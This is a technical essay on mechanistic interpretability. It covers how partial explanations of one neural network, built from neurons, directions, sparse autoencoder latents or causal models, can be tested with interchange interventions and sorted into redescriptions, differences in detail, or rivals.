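# Combining partial explanations written in different decompositions of one neural network

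## Why one network receives several explanations

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates layer by layer. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, but no one specifies what the activations should stand for. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's weights and activations to find out what the activations stand for and how the network produces its outputs.

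Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A decomposition is a way of breaking the network into parts. Researchers have to choose one first, and the choice limits what they can find. For example, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if a network stores information in combinations of neurons, studying single neurons will reveal little. The paper proposes a less familiar unit, the product of a vector for an item and a vector for the role the item fills.

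Two teams that decompose the same network differently produce two explanations of it. Each is usually a partial explanation, meaning it covers only some inputs, some parts of the network or some of the effect. Anyone who has both explanations has to work out whether they conflict and, if not, how they fit together.

### The units on offer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations for each one, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds an output computed from that token's vector alone. The MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix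 to return to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's vector just after the nonlinear function.

A neuron is also the simplest case of a direction. Any unit vector in activation space defines a direction, and the direction's value on an input is the dot product of that vector with the activations. Researchers use directions to look for features, which are properties the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Some properties need more than one number. A position on a circle, for example, needs two. The natural unit for such a property is a subspace, a set of directions treated together.

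To look for directions without a list of properties in hand, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few directions at a time. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

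Each entry of $z$ is the activation value of one latent, each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that latent's decoder direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so only a few latents are active on any token. Training usually holds the decoder columns at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

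The reconstruction is never exact. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write the leftover as an error term, $h = \hat h + \varepsilon(h)$. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, this term accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. An explanation in terms of latents does not cover whatever is in $\varepsilon$. The dictionary is also not unique, since a second training run with a different random seed can produce substantially different latents.

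An SAE describes activations at one place in a network but not the computation that produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that one SAE latent typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a latent back through the MLP gives either an enormous graph or one that mixes what holds on a single input with what holds in general. They instead use a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input, through a wide layer in which few units are active. The transcoder can then replace the MLP during analysis. A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The replacement is only approximate. Barez and colleagues report a test on an 18-layer model in which swapping every MLP for its reconstruction left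 the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the prompts.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is said to produce a given behaviour. Its nodes can be neurons, latents, attention heads or whole blocks, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Two circuits for the same behaviour can therefore have conflicting connections, or simply use different kinds of nodes.

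### Superposition and the case against neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several properties that look unrelated. This makes the neuron a less obvious unit of explanation than it would be if each one responded to a single property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If a network stores features along such directions, each feature interferes slightly with the others, but the total interference stays low as long as few features are present at once.

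Toy Models of Superposition describes small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

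In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can recover $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This fails only when both features are present, with probability $p^2$. The decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95 percent at $p = 0.05$. The best linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

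Researchers turned to SAEs mainly because, if features outnumber neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. Early comparisons supported the move. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random SAE latents with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. A second model wrote a description of each latent and neuron, then predicted its activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher.

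The move is popular, but the theory behind it is not fully settled. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues use a simple example to show why polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition.

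### A network with two correct explanations

That rotated arrangement makes a useful test case. Let a network take two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and compute

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = 2a$$

One explanation goes unit by unit. The first unit adds $b$ to $a$, the second subtracts $b$ from $a$, and the output sums the two, so $b$ enters twice and cancels. Another explanation uses directions. Define

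$$u = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,a, \qquad v = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,b$$

Since $y = \sqrt2\,u$, the output depends only on $u$. In this explanation nothing cancels, because $u$ carries $a$ and $b$ lies along a direction orthogonal to the output weights.

The two accounts predict the same result for every experiment, though they sound incompatible because $b$ plays an active part in only one. For example, if we set $h_1$ to zero, the unit account gives an output of $h_2 = a - b$. In the direction account, $u$ drops to $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ again gives $a - b$. Both accounts are correct, for a reason that applies beyond this example. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $M$ and the following weights by $M^{-1}$ gives an identical network with entirely different coordinates.

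Researchers dispute how far this tolerance should extend. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, discuss a linear network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The third unit evidently does the copying. But editing the activations along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ can also change the output from $x$ to some new $x'$, even though this leaves the third unit unchanged and activates the second, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues had called this an illusion. Their test removes the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero and checks whether the effect collapses. Wu and colleagues ran the same test on the third unit, and it failed too. Changing the input from 1 to 5 should give an output of 5, but after the removal it gave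 1.8.

So the test is too strict, because it rejects an explanation that both sides accept. This does not show that the route through the dormant unit is part of how the network copies anything on an ordinary input. The two accounts of $y = 2a$ are better supported, since both describe what happens in a normal run.

Now put a ReLU on each unit, so that $y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$. The output then takes three forms:

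- $2a$ when $a \ge |b|$, so that both units are on
- $0$ when $a \le -|b|$, so that both are off
- $a + |b|$ in between, with one unit on

With $a = 1$, the output is 2 when $b = 0$ and 4 when $b = 3$. The output weights still use only the sum of the two units, but $b$ no longer always cancels, so that sum can depend on $b$ as well as $a$. The earlier direction-based explanation is now only partial, true where $a \ge |b|$ and false elsewhere.

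The neuron axes matter now because the ReLU acts on each axis separately. Rotating the activations before the ReLU gives a different result from rotating them after it, so the trick with $M$ and $M^{-1}$ no longer works. One can still write the rule in terms of $u$ and $v$, but each threshold then depends on both, whereas in terms of neurons it depends on one number. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and normally reserve the word "neuron" for them. The middle of an MLP has a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

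### How much of a behaviour a circuit explains

To score a circuit, researchers pick a number that measures the behaviour. For subject–verb agreement it might be how strongly the network prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They then switch parts of the network off, commonly by mean ablation, which sets each unjustified part to its average value over a dataset. Write $m(M)$ for the average score of the full network, $m(C)$ for the score with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ for the score with the circuit itself ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score with everything ablated. In the form that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

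$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" is misleading here, because a low score means a complete circuit. Barez and colleagues use the term in the opposite sense, giving high scores to circuits that account for most of the behaviour, so readers may need to convert published figures before comparing them.

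Both faithfulness and completeness are necessary. Suppose a network has two routes to an answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one route has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit leaves something out, because the other route still produces the answer without it. Even then, the second route may not matter when the network runs normally. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

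The scores also depend on the decomposition. Suppose that in the earlier linear network, $a$ and $b$ vary independently around zero, and the network is scored by the average of $a \times y$. Keeping only $h_1$ or only $h_2$ gives a faithfulness of one half and a completeness of one half, while keeping only $u$ gives a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The neuron explanation is still correct, but its circuit needs both units to reach the scores that the direction explanation reaches with one node.

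In real models, the difference in size between neuron circuits and latent circuits once seemed decisive against neurons. Marks and colleagues could explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes, counting latents and error terms, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They cautioned that an error term is a whole vector, so comparing it with a single neuron is unfair. They also counted the coordinates of any activation vector as neurons, even where there was no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, using the MLP's activations after the nonlinearity as neurons. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. With a better method of selecting nodes, around 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Much of the earlier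 evidence against neurons, at least as units for circuits, seems to have come from using the wrong coordinates.

### Partial in what way?

An explanation can fall short of the whole in at least four ways.

- It may cover only some inputs. Some circuits describe a single prompt and others a dataset. Marks and colleagues found that their circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") shared a good deal with the one for prepositional phrases and less with the one for simple sentences, so neither amounts to an explanation of agreement in general.
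- It may cover only some layers or components. The same authors scored their circuits from layer 2 onward, because earlier components tend to handle particular words that might not recur in the test data. Circuits built on cross-layer transcoders take the attention patterns as given and leave open why the network attends where it does.
- It may account for only a share of the effect. To get a graph small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until 86 remained. The result is a readable story about two pathways, with a faithfulness of 0.21.
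- It may stop at a coarse level of detail. "This MLP retrieves facts about Paris" names a place. It leaves out which neurons or latents do the retrieving, and how.

The 86-node circuit covers only one sentence construction and recovers only about a fifth of the score, measured from layer 2 onward. A second explanation of the same model could cover another construction and recover more of the score without contradicting the first.

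Explanations also differ in the kind of evidence behind them, and the vocabulary often hides this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" stand for different quantities in different papers. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but the network may not use that information. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the conditions tested, but other parts of the network may matter just as much. Listing both results as "the refusal feature" treats them as claims about the same thing, which nobody has shown.

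Hu and colleagues regard neurons, features, circuits and larger population patterns as compatible objects of explanation, and advise treating the choice among them as a hypothesis. This is sensible advice for a single study, but it doesn't cover how to combine two. A combined explanation, unlike a list, needs a stated rule for how its parts fit together.

The linear network shows why the rule is needed. Three findings about it are all true: $h_1$ accounts for half the score, $h_2$ accounts for half, and $u$ accounts for all of it. Added together, they account for twice the score. The equation $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt2$ shows that the third finding describes the same activity as the first two. It also lets someone who knows only the explanation in terms of the direction $u$ predict the effect of ablating a neuron. Once the ReLUs are added, a combined explanation must also state the range in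 which the explanation in terms of $u$ holds, $a \ge |b|$, and give some account of the inputs outside it.

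## Stating each explanation as a causal model that can be tested

A rule for fitting two explanations together has to refer to both, so both need a common form. We can put any partial explanation into such a form by specifying three things:

- a causal model, which lists the explanation's variables and how each depends on the others
- an alignment map, the rule for which activations stand for which variable, and for which value
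- the set of inputs on which the explanation should hold

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and several other methods in terms of causal models. This makes causal models a reasonable choice for comparing explanations from different methods.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and computes the remaining variables in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so changes upstream no longer affect that variable, and the variables downstream are computed using the constant.

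A neural network is a causal model. In the linear network with $h_1 = a+b$, $h_2 = a-b$ and $y = h_1+h_2$, the variables are $a$, $b$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$. The neuron explanation uses the same variables, so each one maps to itself. The direction explanation can use fewer variables. For example, the claim that the network carries $a$ to the output and doubles it can be written as a causal model with inputs $A$ and $B$, one intermediate variable $P$ and an output $Y$, with the mechanisms $P = A$ and $Y = 2P$. Since $u = \sqrt2\,a$, the alignment map is $P = u/\sqrt2$, and the other direction, $v$, is not mapped to any variable.

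### When an explanation matches a network

An explanation should do more than give the right outputs, since many procedures compute $2a$. It should also give the right outputs when we interfere with the network. Let $N$ be the network, $H$ the explanation's causal model, and $N_i(x)$ the values of all the network's variables when we run it on input $x$ under intervention $i$. We need three translations: $\delta$ for inputs, $\omega$ for interventions and $\tau$ for complete states. In the version that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use, $H$ is an exact transformation of $N$ if, for every input and every intervention under consideration,

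$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(x)\big)$$

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run the explanation. Both procedures must give the same final result, which is why people say that the equation commutes.

Exact transformation alone is very permissive, because $\tau$ may mix the network's variables in any way. Constructive causal abstraction requires that each variable of the explanation have its own group of network variables, that groups not overlap, and that each variable's value be a function of its group alone. Some network variables may belong to no group. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a hand-built example in which two neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2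 - x_1)$. Together they represent the variable "the first two inputs are the same", which is true exactly when the two neurons have equal values.

The commuting equation compares whole runs, so it can hold even if no identifiable part of the network corresponds to a given mechanism in the explanation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that constructive abstraction and the versions based on swapping activations all obey one consistency equation of this kind. It also defines a stricter version in which each mechanism of the explanation must match a specific part of the network's computation. How often real examples meet the stricter standard is an open question.

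### Why directions need a change of basis

The direction explanation does not meet the definition of constructive abstraction as it stands. Both $u$ and $v$ depend on both neurons, so we cannot divide the neurons into one group for $u$ and another for $v$. We can fix this by first replacing the variables $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $u$ and $v$, a step that Geiger, Harding and Icard call a translation. This loses no information because the change is invertible. We then assign $u$ to $P$ and leave $v$ unused.

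Translation changes what counts as a simple intervention. Fixing $u$ at a value $c$ while leaving $v$ alone is one step in the new coordinates. In the old ones, it means replacing the mechanisms of both neurons:

$$h_1 = \frac{c+v}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{c-v}{\sqrt2}$$

Neither neuron becomes constant, since $v$ still varies with $b$.

This step is also necessary for trained networks. In the hierarchical equality task, a network sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work could not find separate groups of neurons for these intermediate answers in a trained network, but that rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the answers.

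### Swapping part of one run into another

One could set a neuron or a direction to infinitely many values, most of which never occur. Interchange interventions avoid this choice by taking the value from another run. We run the network on a base input, replace part of its state with the state that part has on a source input, and let the rest of the computation continue. We then make the same replacement to the corresponding variable in the explanation to get its prediction.

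Take the base input $a=3$, $b=1$ and the source input $a=5$, $b=2$. The base run has $(h_1,h_2) = (4,2)$ and output 6, and the source run has $(7,3)$ and output 10. There are four ways to swap a single unit:

| What we swap | $(h_1,h_2)$ afterwards | Output | Which coordinates state it as a single swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $(6,4)$ | 10 | directions |
| $v$ | $(5,1)$ | 6 | directions |
| $h_1$ | $(7,2)$ | 9 | neurons |
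| $h_2$ | $(4,3)$ | 7 | neurons |

A model with both neurons can still predict the output of 10, but only by setting $h_1$ to 6 and $h_2$ to 4, values that occur in neither run. Likewise, a model with both directions predicts the output of 9 by setting $u$ to $9/\sqrt2$ and $v$ to $5/\sqrt2$. The small model containing only $P$ can make the first prediction but not the third, because the output of 9 is $(5+2)+(3-1)$, which depends on $b$ in both runs, and $P$ keeps only $a$. The small model therefore doesn't conflict with the neuron model here, since it makes no prediction.

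Choosing the set of inputs takes more care when the network is nonlinear. If each unit again has a ReLU, and $u$ is the direction just before the ReLUs, the explanation $y = 2a$ holds where $a \ge |b|$. The inputs $a=3$, $b=2$ and $a=1$, $b=0$ both satisfy this. If we use the first as the base and swap in $u$ from the second, the units receive 3 and $-1$, and the output is 3 rather than the predicted 2. The swap has combined $a=1$ with $b=2$, which is outside the explanation's range. To test the explanation fairly, we have to list acceptable pairs of base and source, not just acceptable inputs.

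### Learning the rotation

In the toy network we knew which direction to swap. In a language model we usually don't, and distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it by training. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable of the explanation, a place in the network and a number of directions $k$.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the explanation on the base, with the chosen variable set to its value on the source. The result is the target output.
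3. Run the network on both inputs to get activations $h$ and $h'$, and replace $h$ with $h + RR^\top(h'-h)$. The columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, so this swaps the part of the state that lies in their span and leaves the rest.
4. Finish the run, measure how far the network's output is from the target with the cross-entropy loss, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
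5. After many such pairs, test $R$ on new ones.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs $D$ on which the network and the explanation give the same output after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf 1\big[N_{\text{swap}}(x,x') = H_{\text{swap}}(x,x')\big]$$

In the linear toy example, the direction $u$ scores 1 as an alignment for $P$. The neuron $h_1$ succeeds only on pairs in which $a-b$ is the same for both inputs. Its low score shows that $h_1$ does not represent $P$, but does not count against the neuron explanation.

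In ordinary DAS, the researcher must choose the size of the subspace, $k$, in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ along with the rotation.

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score. The score means only that every intervention tested has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm, a condition that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states formally. The original DAS paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found perfect alignments for two kinds of variable, one for whether objects were equal and the other for whether one word entailed another. On closer inspection, the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation did not.

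Vague explanations also score well. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested several explanations at each layer with $k = 256$. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, several explanations fitted partly, and the best of those involving a partial sum was that the model had already added the first two numbers. But the explanation in which a single variable holds the total scored perfectly at every layer, even before the model had added anything. A subspace that carries everything relevant about the input will pass this test whether or not the model has done any addition. The partial fits in the middle layers led Pîslar and colleagues to let the causal model vary with the input.

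### Alignment maps that are too powerful

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
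- The activations in every layer still determine the input.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activations determine the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed. If some activation vector leads to each output, the map can always select one that produces the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep the input recoverable from its activations and turn the selected vector into an output.

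The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on hierarchical equality. They compared three kinds of map in a small three-layer network: groups of neurons, rotations, and an invertible neural network. IIA for the pair-by-pair algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer with rotations but not with the invertible network, so the drop does not necessarily show where the network finishes comparing the pairs. The most complex maps reached more than 80 percent IIA even on a randomly initialised network. However, for an algorithm that merely copies the first object to an intermediate variable, IIA stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of map, apparently because the invertible network was too small.

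The second task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so these results go beyond it.

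Restricting the maps to linear ones helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave almost perfect IIA throughout training, including before the model had learned anything. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. A measure of the network's algorithm should behave this way, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. They also found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may be learning some of the task. Linear maps would also miss the scheme that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite in small recurrent networks, which store a symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation. The dilemma in the paper's title is that strict maps may miss real structure while flexible ones may find structure that isn't there, and no one has a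 principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs gives a second defence. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard appeal to generalisation in their reply to the theorem. They accept that even a contorted map gives real control over the network, and so shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that an implementation only explains much if it helps predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find the map. Two explanations should therefore be compared using the same class of maps and the same unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise, one may score better just because its map is more powerful.

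### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Even the simplest linear map, a single direction, can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that swapping a direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. In the earlier network, which copies $x$ through three units with values $(x,0,x)$ and output weights $(0,2,1)$, the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ combines a disconnected unit with a dormant one. The first unit is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is zero on every input, though a nonzero value would change the output.

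Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Along this direction, the whole difference between the runs comes from the disconnected unit. The swap spreads that difference over both units and changes the state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the direction carried $x$. Swapping either unit alone would not have changed the output. No input produces the state $(3,2,1)$, whereas swapping $u$ in the two-unit network gave $(6,4)$, the state that network has on the input $a=5$, $b=1$.

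MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons of each MLP feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to find a direction for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 percent means the preference fell to zero on average. The learned direction scored 46.7 percent, but only 13.5 percent without its disconnected part. Swapping the entire MLP activation scored −8 percent, which means the preference grew slightly. A direction in the residual stream scored 140.7 percent, and 127.5 percent without its disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues accepted it as genuine.

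Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They argue that the test also rejects an obviously correct unit in the copying network, and they give a general explanation. Activations on ordinary inputs vary in some directions that later weights ignore, and nothing in training prevents this, so a correct direction may also have a disconnected part. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, against a task accuracy of 91.6 percent, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. The measure of preference can be misleading, since reducing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as an effect of about 50 percent without changing the answer. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues regard as overfitting.

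Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about the measure. Several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP direction is a poor alignment for the order of the names, but a low IIA does not explain why part of a layer has a large effect when the whole layer has almost none.

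Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, supply an explanation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. In the two-unit network, the sum is exact. For the pair in the table, swapping $h_1$ adds 3 to the output and swapping $h_2$ adds 1, while $u$ adds 4 and $v$ adds 0. Let $w = (1,1)$ be the output weights and $\Delta = (3,1)$ the difference between the runs. The largest effect of any single direction is

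$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big) = \tfrac12\big(4+\sqrt{20}\big) \approx 4.24$$

The direction that achieves this lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and the direction perpendicular to it contributes $-0.24$. So a method that always rewarded a larger effect would replace $u$, which is exactly right, with a direction that overshoots.

DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss behaves much like that. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, its median score is two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS at the last state before the output in fourteen models, using a loss that targeted the effect of swapping the whole state, and most of the excess over that swap disappeared. They propose the whole-state swap as the reference for any learned direction because it involves no training. By this standard, the entire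 effect of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction is excess. Part of the effect of their accepted direction in the residual stream is also excess, since swapping the full residual stream scored 123.6 percent.

An excess can also occur when no pathway is dormant. In the two-unit network, suppose two inputs both have $a=3$, with $b=1$ in the first and $b=2$ in the second. Swapping the second input's whole layer into the first run leaves the output at 6, but swapping in $h_1$ alone raises it to 7. Neither neuron is dormant, because each passes $b$ on in every normal run and the two contributions cancel. Makelov and colleagues considered this interpretation of their own result but thought it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain pairs of subspaces that cancel perfectly. Telling the two interpretations apart requires more than the swaps. One also has to check which activations occur on ordinary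 inputs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including DAS, push activations away from those that occur naturally. They consider this harmless for many purposes if the difference does not affect later computation, but potentially serious if it activates units that are normally inactive. In one of their constructed examples, an intervention changes the network's classification as intended, but through a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. In another, the same change has no visible side effect until the context shifts, and then the network picks a third class. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving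 this term a small weight brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. They warn that reducing the distance makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but does not rule it out.

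## Deciding whether two explanations compete

Two explanations of a network can contradict each other about what it computes even if both score perfectly on swaps. Two explanations can also seem to conflict but be equivalent, like the neuron and direction accounts of $y = 2a$. We need a definition of conflict to tell these cases apart.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many explanations that seem to conflict have different goals or simplify the network differently. An account of how a model chooses between "is" and "are" doesn't compete with an account of how it refuses harmful requests. An account in terms of whole attention heads doesn't necessarily compete with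 one in terms of neurons, either.

The part about location is too strict for some claims. "This neuron carries the answer" and "that neuron carries the answer" can both be true unless one of them means that *only* its neuron does. Published explanations often leave the "only" unstated, so the first step is to determine whether each claim is exclusive and state that explicitly.

### Sorting a pair

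If each explanation is in the common form, with a causal model, an alignment map and a set of inputs, we can use the following steps to decide whether the two compete.

1. Compare what the explanations are about. If their inputs or their parts of the network do not overlap, they are accounts of different inputs or parts. Test each where it applies. If they cover different parts on the same inputs, also intervene on both parts in one run, because the parts may interact in a way that neither explanation mentions.
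2. Look for an invertible translation between their variables, drawn from a class chosen in advance, such as rotations. If every intervention in one explanation has a counterpart in the other with the same predicted output, they are redescriptions of one mechanism. A calculation settles this, since no experiment on the network could separate them.
3. Look for a translation that works in one direction only, merging several states of the detailed explanation into one state of the coarse one. If it preserves the predictions, the explanations differ in level of detail. To check the coarse one, swap between states that it treats as the same. Its predicted output should not change, and neither should the network's.
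4. Look for an intervention on which both explanations make a prediction and the predictions differ. If there is one, they are rivals. Running it refutes at least one of them, and possibly both.
5. If no translation turns up and no feasible intervention separates them, record the pair as undecided.

The small networks from the earlier sections give an example of each relation. Swaps in the table go from the source $a=5$, $b=2$ into the base $a=3$, $b=1$ unless otherwise noted.

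| Pair of claims | Relation | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The output sums $h_1$ and $h_2$; the output is $\sqrt2\,u$ | Redescriptions | Rotating the coordinates turns one into the other |
| With ReLUs, $y=2a$ where $a\ge\lvert b\rvert$; $y=0$ where $a\le-\lvert b\rvert$ | Different inputs | Except at $a=b=0$, where they agree, no input satisfies both conditions |
| The network computes $a+b$ and $a-b$ and adds them; it doubles $a$ | Different levels of detail | Swapping the whole layer between inputs with equal $a$ leaves the output alone |
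| The variable $a$ is located in $h_1$; it is located in $u$ | Rivals | Both predict 10 after their own swap; $h_1$ gives 9 and $u$ gives 10 |

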